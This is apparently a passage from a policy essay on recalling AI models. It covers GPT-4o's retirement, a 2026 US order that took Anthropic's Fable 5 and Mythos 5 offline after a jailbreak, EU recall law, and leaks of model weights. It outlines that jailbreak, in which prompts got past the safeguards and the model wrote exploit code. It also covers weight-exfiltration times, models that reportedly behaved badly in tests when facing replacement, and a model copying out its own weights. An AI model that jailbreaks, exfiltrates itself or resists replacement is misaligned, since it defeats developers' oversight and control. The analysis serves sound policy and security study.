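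This recall was technically about as easy as it could be, and OpenAI had the authority to carry it out, but the company changed its mind within about a day. EchoStar had resisted a court order to disable its customers' recorders partly because complying would have lost it money. OpenAI had a similar reason to reverse its decision, since the people complaining included subscribers who could cancel.

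A developer would probably resist demands to restore a model for longer than OpenAI did if it had withdrawn the model because it was dangerous. OpenAI had little to lose by bringing back GPT-4o, which it was still running for API customers. But more people and businesses would depend on a more useful model, and they would have more reason to demand its return.

Users' attachment to GPT-4o was itself a safety concern. Shortly before the launch, OpenAI had acknowledged that the model sometimes failed to recognize signs of delusion or emotional dependency. It may therefore have been most likely to harm some of the people who most wanted it back.

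### Switching models in the middle of a conversation

After GPT-4o returned, paying users who selected it could still be switched to another model. In September 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that the system might do this partway through a conversation about a sensitive or emotional topic, whichever model the user had chosen. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) describes this switching as one of the grievances that kept the campaign going.

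OpenAI could thus withdraw GPT-4o for a single message and leave it in the menu for other messages. This is much more precise than deleting a whole book or revoking a company's certificate, and it lets developers limit a model in the situations that worry them most. It is also harder for users to detect. Campaigners asked OpenAI to stop passing off other models as GPT-4o.

### Retirement from ChatGPT

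On January 29, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, along with several other models. It explained that it had brought the model back because some subscribers needed more time to move their work and preferred its warmth. In response, it had tried to give newer models a friendlier personality, better support for creative work, and settings for warmth and enthusiasm. Only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, and OpenAI wanted to focus on the models most people used.

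OpenAI did not say how many people that was. If ChatGPT still had the 700 million weekly users it had the previous August, 0.1% would be 700,000 people, but the 0.1% was a daily share.

The percentage also depends on whom OpenAI counted. *Save GPT-4o*, a petition, objected that free users could not choose the model and that ChatGPT kept switching other people to GPT-5. The point about free users is a good one. If one user in twenty paid and OpenAI's figure included everyone, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who had the choice, which is still a small minority.

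Litigation may have been another reason for the withdrawal. Small (2026), in *OpenAI Just Killed the ChatGPT Model*, noted that several wrongful-death lawsuits against OpenAI mentioned GPT-4o. The company did not refer to the lawsuits in its announcement, and it kept offering the model through the API.

Opponents also complained that fifteen days' notice was not "plenty", and the #keep4o movement's *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) accused OpenAI of breaking its promises. OpenAI allowed more time for some later retirements. On May 28 it gave 30 days' notice to users of GPT-4.5 and 90 days' notice to users of o3, according to its *Model release notes*.

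Wu collected 61,846 #keep4o posts from August 2025 to March 2026 and used GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of the model, to sort them. About 23,000 gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o or opposing the changes to it, and some gave more than one:

| Reason | Share of posts giving a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship | 37% |
| The model's style or the quality of its answers | 31% |
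| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29% |
| No equivalent replacement | 28% |
| Wider public or ethical concerns | 25% |
| Personalized help and a shared history of working together | 11% |

These figures are rough. Wu has so far checked the sorting of reasons on a sample of only 200 posts, where a human reader and a majority of five AI models agreed moderately well. The full set of posts came from 6,270 accounts, about ten each on average, so a few very active people may have influenced the results.

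Some of the distress was probably serious, even if few people felt it. Stephanie Johnson, a clinical psychologist, told Fortune (2026) that healthy users might be fine without the chatbot, but others could go through something like grief. She also thought a friendly chatbot could help isolated or neurodivergent people practice social skills.

This time OpenAI did not reverse its decision, although more than 21,000 people had signed a petition to keep the model by mid-February. About thirty people held a vigil outside the company's San Francisco headquarters on February 28, according to 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology news site.

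The protesters' reasons had changed little since August, but most users had since moved to newer models. OpenAI had first tried to move everyone in a day. The second time, it removed the model after six months, during which users could try the alternatives and OpenAI could improve them. A developer that can wait may be able to withdraw a popular model this way, but six months may be too long to wait if the model is dangerous.

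### Replaced, shut down or deleted

OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT on February 13, but programmers could still use it through the API, as could anyone using a chat app built on the API. Business, Enterprise and Edu customers also kept it until April 3 in Custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT set up for particular tasks, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

OpenAI is removing GPT-4o from the API in stages. On February 17 it removed chatgpt-4o-latest, the API name for the version used in ChatGPT. Wu reports that the newest dated snapshot of GPT-4o is from November 2024, and that OpenAI never issued one of the later ChatGPT version. People who switched to the API could therefore get GPT-4o, but perhaps not quite the version they had used in ChatGPT.

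OpenAI scheduled the oldest GPT-4o snapshot, from May 2024, to shut down on October 23, 2026. Batista's *Fim de uma era* (2026) confirmed that OpenAI shut down old versions of GPT-4 and o1 that day. GPT-4o itself is due to leave the API on January 14, 2027, according to Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026).

Removing a model from every public interface does not destroy it. On its API page, OpenAI defines a shut-down model as one that "no longer accepts requests through the standard API". The weights may remain in storage, and OpenAI could load them onto its servers again. Only deleting every copy of the weights would make the withdrawal permanent.

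In July 2026, a coalition led by an Austrian digital rights group asked OpenAI to publish the weights of the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, or at least to promise not to delete them. 量子位 reported that OpenAI had not replied as of October 11. OpenAI could never withdraw GPT-4o again if it published the weights, but it would remain free to offer or withhold the model if it only promised to keep them.

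### Keeping the weights of retired models

On November 4, 2025, in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, promised to preserve, for at least as long as the company exists, the weights of every model it had publicly released. The promise also covers future models that it uses heavily inside the company. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, Mowshowitz wrote that this went beyond anything he had seen from other AI labs.

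Storing a model's weights is much cheaper than keeping the model available. Anthropic called preservation a "low-cost first step", but explained that the cost of serving models to the public rises roughly in proportion to their number. It chose to preserve them partly because some users value a particular model and researchers want to compare old models with new ones. It was also concerned that models might have welfare that matters morally, and that some had behaved badly in tests when faced with replacement.

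Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on January 5, 2026, but kept it available to all paying users of its website and, on request, through its API. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* does not promise the same for other models.

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, objects to preserving every model. In *On model weight preservation*, he imagines that a company discovers after release that its model is extremely good at something like designing biological weapons. The company shuts the model down but keeps the weights. Someone could then steal them, or an AI system could copy them out. He concludes that Anthropic should not keep its promise to preserve weights in such a case, and so should not have made it.

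His objection is weak for GPT-4o, which hundreds of millions of people had already used, but much stronger for a model withdrawn because of its capabilities. Keeping the weights lets a developer correct a mistaken recall, but it also leaves a complete copy that someone might steal. A reader of Häggström's post suggested a compromise: store the weights offline in a high-security facility, let safety researchers study them there, and delete them on a fixed date. Anthropic's promise, as written, would not allow that deletion while the company exists.

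## The US order that took Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to tell which users were foreign, so it switched off both models for everyone that night. It thought the recall was a mistake but carried it out within about five hours. Unlike OpenAI, which chose to withdraw GPT-4o and could restore it at any time, Anthropic needed the government's agreement to bring its models back.

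### How quickly access ended

Anthropic had released both models on June 9. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was available to the public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of organizations in Project Glasswing, its program for defending software against attack.

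The order came in a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, which Anthropic received at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on a Friday. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the order covered foreign nationals inside the United States and abroad, including the company's employees. Gizmodo's *Feds’ Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic’s Most Powerful Models* reported that Anthropic had less than ninety minutes to comply and that Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if it did not.

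Anthropic knew its users' email addresses and roughly where they were connecting from, but not their nationality. The think tank R Street pointed out that people can easily disguise their location, and that even a correct location would not have helped, because the order also applied to a foreign engineer in San Francisco. An American could also have passed the model's answers to a foreigner.

The programmer Willison (2026) recorded when he lost access to Fable 5. At 9:01 p.m., eleven minutes after Anthropic announced the suspension, he could still use the model on the company's website. He then ran a script that sent it a greeting about once a minute. The model replied just before 9:58, but at 9:59 the script got an error message recommending Opus 4.8, an older Claude model. If Anthropic really had only ninety minutes, his access ended about three hours after the deadline.

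Many people used Fable 5 through other companies. Amazon's cloud service, AWS, posted a notice saying that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for all users in all regions; IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026) reproduces it. GitHub (2026) suspended Fable 5 throughout Copilot, its coding assistant, the same day. Pingoru's *Notion incident* (2026) shows that Notion, which makes workplace software, had disabled the model by 11:04 p.m. and moved customers' custom agents to Opus 4.8. The times below are Eastern, converted where necessary from what appears to be universal time. The time of Anthropic's notice comes from Pulsetic's *We’ve suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026), and the time for Netlify, a web-hosting company, comes from Pingoru's *Netlify incident* (2026).

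| Time | Event | Time since the letter |
|---|---|---|
| 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives the letter | – |
| 8:50 p.m. | Anthropic announces the suspension | 3 h 29 min |
| 9:26 p.m. | AWS announces that it is revoking access | 4 h 5 min |
| 9:59 p.m. | Willison's requests begin to fail | 4 h 38 min |
| 11:04 p.m. | Notion announces that it has disabled Fable 5 | 5 h 43 min |
| 4:25 a.m. | Netlify announces that requests are failing | 11 h 4 min |

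Most of these are the times of announcements, so they don't show exactly when each company's customers lost the model. Netlify passed its customers' requests on to Anthropic, so those requests probably began to fail at about the same time as Willison's. AWS sold access to the models through its own service, so the recall there required AWS to act when Anthropic asked. A developer that offers a model through cloud partners therefore needs their cooperation to recall it, and Anthropic got that cooperation in a few hours.

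### How access returned

Lutnick partly lifted the restrictions on June 26. In a second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to organizations on an approved list, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The list included more than 100 American companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

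This arrangement avoided the problem that had forced Anthropic to shut out everyone. The company could not check each user's nationality, which would have required checking everyone's identity documents, but it knew which organizations were its customers. A developer can easily cut off one customer of a hosted model and keep serving the rest.

The government lifted the controls entirely on June 30, and Anthropic began restoring Fable 5 to the public on July 1. It promised to restore access through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft "as quickly as possible". Notion closed its incident that evening. Fable 5 had been unavailable to the public for more than eighteen days, after a little over three days of public use.

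### Two accounts of the trigger

Lutnick acted after the government learned of a report by researchers at Amazon, which has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic. The researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting Fable 5 that got past its safeguards. The model then identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar and now co-chair of the president's science and technology council, gave the administration's side on X the next day. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), he wrote that the government had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or take the model down, and that Amodei had refused. Sacks said the administration then imposed the controls "reluctantly" and would lift them once Anthropic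 fixed the jailbreak. He argued that a jailbreak that let people operate a cyberweapon was hard to call anything but serious. His account is second-hand, based on conversations with people inside and outside the government.

Anthropic described the same discovery as narrow and minor. It said the government had given it only verbal evidence, the vulnerabilities were simple and already known, and nobody had shown it a jailbreak that had led to harm. Its statement, published the night before Sacks's post, mentions no earlier request to fix the problem. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), four members of Congress, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether the department had made such a request and how long it had waited before issuing the order.

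Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and had seen a copy of Amazon's findings, supported Anthropic on the seriousness of the jailbreak. She wrote that the prompts were designed to support defensive work, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). People who fix vulnerabilities also routinely use code that demonstrates them.

Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), gave Congress a slightly different explanation in July. He would neither confirm nor deny that Amazon's chief executive had contacted the White House. He said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). When a member of Congress asked whether BIS had done the analysis itself, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another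 part of the Commerce Department. By Anthropic's account, CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards Fable 5 had before the shutdown and those it had afterward, and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If so, the government's technical staff had a higher opinion of the original safeguards than the order suggests.

A jailbreak of Fable 5 also does not fully explain why Lutnick restricted Mythos 5, which never had the same safeguards and was available only to selected partners. Semafor reported, citing a single unnamed person familiar with the matter, that the White House had acted partly because it suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. That would explain the restriction on Mythos much better, but Anthropic said the White House had not raised Chinese access in their conversations about the jailbreak.

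### Recalling one model among many

After the shutdown, Anthropic gave other models the tasks from Amazon's report. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot found the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5. Every model Anthropic tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, could produce the same demonstration of the exploit.

Kimi K2.7 matters most here because Moonshot publishes the weights of its K2 models, so no American order can switch them off. Even if the government had taken every American model offline, an attacker could still have used Kimi to do what worried Amazon's researchers.

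These tests do not establish how dangerous the jailbreak was. Anthropic ran them itself and had an obvious interest in the result. The tasks were also easy enough for much weaker models, so the results are little evidence of what the jailbreak might have achieved on a hard one. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better than any other model at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and Fable 5 has the same underlying model. The government could reasonably worry that a jailbreak that worked on easy tasks would also work on harder ones. The best check would be to try the jailbreak on a task that only Mythos 5 could do. Anthropic says the jailbreak exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but has not described such a test.

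*Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) describes two standards a government could use to decide when to restrict a model. Under the first, which Hoefer calls incremental risk, the government considers whether the model lets an adversary do anything that other available tools do not. By this standard, there was little reason to restrict Fable 5 over the jailbreak. Under the second, the government can restrict any model that has a sensitive ability, regardless of what else is available. Nearly every advanced model would then be a candidate, but the government applied the order to only two models from one company.

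Hoefer takes the broader standard seriously because nobody can take back an ability once it has spread, so waiting for proof that a model is uniquely dangerous may mean acting too late. The broader standard is also easier to apply, since officials do not need to know what every other model can do.

The argument for acting early is strongest when a company is about to publish a model's weights. With a hosted model, the government can wait a few days for better evidence and still recall every copy that users rely on. Waiting is risky because someone could use the model for an attack in the meantime, or copy its abilities through distillation. But the government could have spent the weekend comparing Fable 5 with other models before it cut off the public.

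The outcome suggests that the recall worked mainly as pressure on Anthropic. Anthropic returned the model to the market with the same weights and a new filter that blocks the technique from Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. A developer can add such a filter to a hosted model while it is in use. If Sacks is right, the administration had asked for roughly this and ordered a shutdown only when Anthropic refused.

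Anthropic is now drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies. The scale would score how much a jailbreak adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily an attacker could use it, and how easily people could find it. Amazon's discovery would score low on the first measure, because weaker models could do the same things. A scale like this would have given both sides a more definite basis for their argument in June, but the companies writing it would benefit from low scores.

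### An export order sent by letter

The Commerce Department controls exports of many civilian products with military uses. Normally it publishes a rule that applies to everyone who sells a given product. It can also send one company a private "is informed" letter, requiring it to get a license for a particular kind of export. These letters take effect immediately, without public comment.

BIS had often used such letters to stop American companies from selling chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls the breadth of this letter unprecedented because it covered foreigners everywhere, including those living in the United States. Rozenshtein writes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that the government had never before used export controls to restrict access to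 an AI model.

Bloomberg published Lutnick's letter to Anthropic on June 16. In it, he told the company to apply for a license before any export or transfer of the models "to any destination worldwide" or to any foreign person, according to NewsTimes' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds problems with how he used the two legal provisions he cited.

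One was section 744.22 of the Export Administration Regulations, which lets BIS require a license when an export might serve military intelligence in certain countries, such as China, Russia and Venezuela. Lutnick applied the same requirement to foreigners of every nationality, including Canadians, and did not explain how military intelligence might use the models.

The other was section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the US Code, part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The four members of Congress asked whether the department had followed the consultation and public notice process that the same section requires. Kessler testified that the letter had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one. The State, Defense and Energy departments help review applications for export licenses, but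 BIS can send an "is informed" letter without their formal approval.

Some press reports named a different basis for the order, control category 4E091, which would have covered the weights of advanced models. According to Harvard Law Review, that category belonged to a Biden administration rule that the Trump administration rescinded in May 2025. By June 2026, Lutnick had no standing control on model weights to apply.

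### Whether using a model remotely is an export

It is unclear whether a developer exports anything when a foreigner uses its hosted model, because the weights stay on the developer's servers.

Under the regulations, giving a foreigner controlled technology or source code inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country, which lawyers call a "deemed export". An engineer at Anthropic who works directly with the weights probably receives technology in this sense, but a customer sees neither the weights nor the code. BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to technology isn't the same as receiving it, and it has long treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

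Harvard Law Review considers the possible government reply that access to a model might eventually give away what its weights contain, because someone who asks it enough questions can train another model on the answers, a process called distillation. But programmers can also reconstruct something like source code from a finished program, and the regulations expressly exclude finished programs from the deemed-export rule. If sharing a finished program doesn't count as exporting its source code, it is hard to see why sharing a model's answers should count as exporting the model.

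Rozenshtein suggests the government could also argue that a particular answer might itself be controlled technology, for instance if it contained the information someone needed to build a controlled cyberweapon. The user would clearly receive that answer. But this argument would justify blocking dangerous answers, and it would mean banning all foreign use only if Anthropic's filters could not be trusted to block them. Lutnick's letter did not mention answers.

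In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology over a network. Its passage suggests that the House thought existing law did not cover such use.

Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former adviser at the Commerce Department, argued that the letter was so badly drafted that it might not restrict ordinary use of the models, Gizmodo reported. On that reading, Anthropic could have kept serving every customer and only kept its foreign employees away from the weights. That would have been a serious risk, because Lutnick had threatened criminal penalties, and Anthropic had just a few hours on a Friday evening to respond. EchoStar left its recorders running for years while it fought TiVo in court, but it had an appeals court's permission for much of that time.

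Treasury sanctions might have been an alternative, since the sanctions against Russia already cover some cloud services. But the law authorizing such sanctions forbids restrictions on "informational materials", which might include a model's answers. Export law also has an exception, for software that a company has already distributed widely, and according to the Harvard Law Review, Anthropic might have been able to use it. The exception seems to fit openly published weights even better, which would leave export controls weakest against the models that are hardest to recall.

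### The lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer in San Jose that makes software for lawyers, challenged the order by suing the government in Washington on June 23. Its development team included Canadians working from Canada, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). The company called the harm to its business "immediate, irreparable, and existential" and argued that it could never regain the ground it was losing to competitors.

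Legion claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5 and argued that the government had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). It also argued that the models and their answers were informational materials. It asked the court to cancel the order and said it would seek an injunction in the meantime.

Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* from Spencer Fane, the firm that represented Legion. No court therefore decided whether remote use of a model is an export, just as no court decided whether Amazon could delete customers' copies of *1984*. A government can avoid a ruling on a recall by ending it before a judge gets to the question. Federal lawsuits usually take far longer than eighteen days, which is a long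 time for a customer to go without a working product.

The Commerce Department can therefore try the same thing again. According to S&P Global, Kessler told Congress that AI companies have now seen that BIS can restrict access to their models. He was referring to companies that do not follow a June 2 executive order, which set up a voluntary system for showing advanced models to the government up to 30 days before release. R Street notes that the executive order rules out mandatory licensing. But companies may find it hard to treat the system as voluntary after seeing what happened to Anthropic. On June 26, the day the government partly restored Mythos 5, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a short list of partners the government had approved.

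### Recall under the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act includes powers to recall an AI system, which means getting it back from the organizations using it, taking it out of service or disabling it. Withdrawing a system means keeping it from reaching the market while it is still in the supply chain. The two differ much like disabling an e-book on customers' devices and removing it from the shop's site.

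Both definitions refer to AI systems, which are finished products such as chatbots. Article 93 gives the European Commission a similar power over general-purpose models, which developers can build into many products. The Commission may ask the provider of such a model to comply with its duties under the Act, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The power began to apply on August 2, 2026, so the Commission could not have used it when Anthropic released Fable 5.

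The procedure is slower than an "is informed" letter and gives the developer more protection. The Commission must give its reasons and normally allow the provider at least ten working days to respond, although it can act sooner in an emergency. Under the US order, Anthropic got less than ninety minutes and no specific reasons. The Commission may also discuss the problem with the provider first, and can make the provider's promises binding instead of ordering a recall. But Article 93 of the Act requires only that a recall be "necessary and appropriate", so much would depend on how the Commission and the courts interpret those words.

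A European recall would also be easier to carry out selectively. The Commission's powers concern the EU market, so a developer could comply by blocking connections from EU countries, without switching off the model elsewhere. Some users would get around the block by disguising their location.

The Act does not require developers to keep their models recallable. A company can publish a model's weights, and the Commission could later ask it to recall them. The company could take the files off its own site, but downloaded copies would keep working. Taking the files down might still legally count as a recall, because the Act defines the term by what a measure aims to achieve.

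### What the shutdown cost users

Most of Anthropic's customers could carry on with a slightly older model, because Opus 4.8 and the other Claude models stayed available throughout. Notion switched its customers' agents automatically. The public had used Fable 5 for less than four days, so probably few businesses depended on it as heavily as Legion said it did. A recall after a year of use would have done much more damage.

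The order also cut off people who were trying to make the models and other software safer. The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the British government, lost access while it was evaluating both models, according to The Next Web. Security experts who signed an open letter to Lutnick complained that American defenders could no longer use the models either. A government that recalls a model because it is dangerous may want to let some testers keep using it. Lutnick later did this for Mythos 5 with a list of approved organizations, which he could have attached to his first letter.

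Some of the disruption continued after July 1. Fable 5 uses classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each conversation and block requests that look dangerous. Anthropic had already set them to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that a jailbreak that got slightly past the limit still wouldn't reach anything dangerous. To satisfy the government, it trained another classifier to block the technique in Amazon's report. Anthropic says this classifier flags harmless requests more often during ordinary programming and debugging. Fable 5 passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8, a weaker model, so users still get an answer.

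Whether the new classifier justifies the extra refusals depends on how much it prevents. If Anthropic is right that much weaker models can do everything in Amazon's report, programmers are putting up with those refusals even though attackers can easily get what the classifier blocks elsewhere. Anthropic promised to refine the classifier to reduce mistaken refusals.

### The sovereignty objection

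The shutdown also alarmed governments not involved in the dispute. When a model runs only on servers controlled by an American company, the US government can try to take it away from users in any country. Users abroad cannot vote in American elections and have little chance of challenging the decision. Zittrain had warned that a government could use a vendor's control over its products against the vendor's customers. Most of the people affected by the shutdown were customers in other countries, including close US allies. Gizmodo reported that President Trump refused British Prime Minister Keir Starmer's request for an exemption.

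*The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) collected European reactions. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and said that if others control the infrastructure, they can unplug it. Aura Salla, a Finnish member of the European Parliament, argued that Europe could not keep building on technology that a foreign government might switch off overnight. Sandra Wachter, who studies technology regulation at Oxford, said that Europeans had always known about this dependence but had never really felt it.

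The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026), published three days after the order, called the shutdown an unprecedented step towards making such cut-offs normal. The council wants Europe to build its own advanced models and the computing power to run them. It is also worried for open-source AI because, in its view, people are using talk of existential risk to justify locking down the best models, which limits competition and makes outside audits harder.

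These proposals would have different effects on recall. If a French company hosted an advanced model on servers in France, it could withdraw the model from everyone in an evening, and the French government could order it to. Europeans would be safer from a US order, but Canadian or Brazilian users would depend on the French government instead. Publishing the weights would protect users in every country from a shutdown, but nobody could then recall the model if it turned out to be dangerous.

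The European Commission had proposed a less drastic remedy on June 3, before Anthropic released the models. Its Cloud and AI Development Act would rate cloud and AI services on a four-level scale of sovereignty and security. One aim is to ensure that no supplier has a "kill switch" over sensitive public services, according to GMF's *Europe Tackles Tech Sovereignty*. The Commission also wants to triple the EU's data center capacity within five to seven years. It estimates that its wider technology package needs a total investment of about €422 billion over a decade, but has not settled how to pay for it.

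The sovereignty rules would apply a strong European standard to only about a tenth of public cloud contracts. Suppliers from anywhere could compete for the rest, and private companies could still buy whatever they liked. Cristina Caffarra, an economist who campaigns for European technology, called the package "very feeble".

### European companies after the shutdown

Many of those companies apparently intended to stay with American suppliers. In Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty*, researchers and analysts said most European businesses choose AI mainly for performance and price. The German software company SAP wrote in June that fully local infrastructure "may be neither feasible nor desirable". But Zach Meyers of the Centre on Regulation in Europe thought companies with valuable trade secrets were taking sovereignty more seriously, citing the Dutch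 chip-equipment maker ASML, which bought a stake in the French AI company Mistral.

The article is weak evidence of how companies responded to the shutdown, because it appeared while the models were still offline, when a large company would hardly have had time to change suppliers. Two of its examples, agreements that Thales and Telefónica signed with American cloud companies in May, show what European companies preferred before the order. Some may have changed their minds since.

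Other companies already used several suppliers. Siemens told reporters that it used American and European models alongside DeepSeek and Qwen, two Chinese model families with published weights. Renault also combined models from several countries. Neither example shows that the shutdown increased the use of open-weight models, since both companies may have adopted them long before June. Measuring that effect would require comparing companies' use of these models before and after June 12, and accounting for changes that were probably happening anyway.

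Using several suppliers protects a company against losing any one of them, and costs much less than building its own model. If a company can move its work to Qwen the next morning, a government's recall of an American model does the company little harm. But the recall also does little for safety, unless the replacement lacks the ability that made the first model dangerous.

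## What recalling a hosted model leaves behind

When Anthropic switched off Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, anyone with a stolen copy of the weights could have kept using it. Someone who had trained another model on Fable 5's answers would also have retained some of its abilities.

### Two leaks of model weights

Meta released Llama, a family of language models, on February 24, 2023. The largest had 65 billion parameters, the numbers that make up a model's weights. Meta offered the models to researchers at universities, government agencies and nongovernmental organizations, approving each request separately. According to *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the researchers had to accept a license that prohibited commercial use. They then downloaded the weights and ran the models on their own machines, with no connection to Meta.

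About a week later, someone posted a link to the whole package on the message board 4chan. The link used BitTorrent, a file-sharing system in which people who download a file also send pieces of it to others, so there is no central server to shut down. Users soon put copies on GitHub and on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. CyberScoop reported that one user asked Meta to add a BitTorrent link to its own GitHub page.

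Meta sent takedown requests, which could get the files removed from a website but had no effect on copies people had already downloaded. The license did not help much either, since most of the new holders had never signed it. Within weeks, programmers had the smallest model running on ordinary laptops. Its 7 billion parameters take up 14 gigabytes at two bytes each, or 3.5 gigabytes when each is rounded to half a byte. In July 2023 Meta released a successor, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download and use commercially, which left little reason to pursue copies of the first.

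Llama had a license but no tether, so Meta had nothing like the connection that let Amazon delete Orwell's novels.

The French company Mistral lost control of a model in January 2024, after giving it to a few selected customers. The model appeared on 4chan as a file called Miqu-1-70B, and in most early tests it did at least as well as Mistral's best open-weight model, according to The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse*. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked it. VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model* quotes him as calling it an old model that Mistral had retrained from Llama 2 and distributed "quite openly".

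Mistral had put a watermark in the leaked version. A watermark can help a developer work out which customer a file came from, much as AACS LA tried to trace pirated films to a particular player. But it does not stop the file from working. Mensch did not try to get the model back, and suggested that the person who posted it might credit Mistral.

### How long it takes to steal a large model

A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte. That fits on a single drive small enough for a pocket. Sending it over a network means sending 8 trillion bits, so at one gigabit (a billion bits) per second it takes 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours. The time depends on how fast data can leave the building:

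| Speed of the connection | Time to send one terabyte |
|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 13 minutes |
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 9 days |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days |

A developer can therefore protect weights by limiting the rate at which data leaves the machines that hold them. Anthropic announced such limits in May 2025, when it tightened security for Claude Opus 4. A limit gives security staff days instead of hours to notice a theft, though theft is still possible. It does not stop an employee from copying the weights onto a drive and carrying them out.

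The model's size offers much less protection after the theft. BitTorrent users can share a terabyte in a few days, even though it is more than 60 billion times the size of the leaked AACS key. Running the model is harder because it needs more than a terabyte of fast memory, which takes at least eight of Nvidia's H200 chips. Few hobbyists own such a machine, but a company or criminal group could rent one.

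The best-known standard for protecting weights comes from the think tank RAND, which in 2024 defined five security levels by the attackers each should stop. The first level should stop amateurs, the third should stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees, and the fifth should stop the most capable governments when stealing the weights is their top priority. RAND thought developers would need years, and help from governments, to reach the fifth level. Anthropic aimed its 2025 measures mainly at attackers without government backing, and did not promise that they would stop a state that targeted the company specifically.

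A model that copied its own weights to a machine outside its developer's control would be as far beyond recall as a stolen one.

### Training one model on another's answers

A competitor who cannot steal a model's weights can still use distillation, which means training a "student" model on the answers of the original "teacher" model.

Suppose a company wants its own model to get better at fixing software. It sends a stronger model 100,000 descriptions of bugs and saves the replies. It then trains the student to predict each reply one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word). At every step, the student gives each possible next token a probability, and the training program measures its error from p, the probability that it gave to the token the teacher actually wrote:

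error = −ln(p)

The error is 1.6 if the student gave that token a probability of 0.2, and 0.1 if it gave 0.9. The program adjusts the student's weights to reduce the average error over all the saved replies. If this goes well, the student also learns to fix bugs that were not among the 100,000.

The student model never receives the teacher's weights. It has its own, often fewer, and runs without contacting the teacher, so the teacher's developer can't disable the student by switching off the teacher.

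Companies often distill their own models to make cheaper versions, which is uncontroversial. The disputes are about competitors who distill a company's models without permission. American developers forbid this in their terms of service, so they regard it as a breach of contract, as Toner (2026) explained in testimony to the US Senate.

### The accusations of 2026

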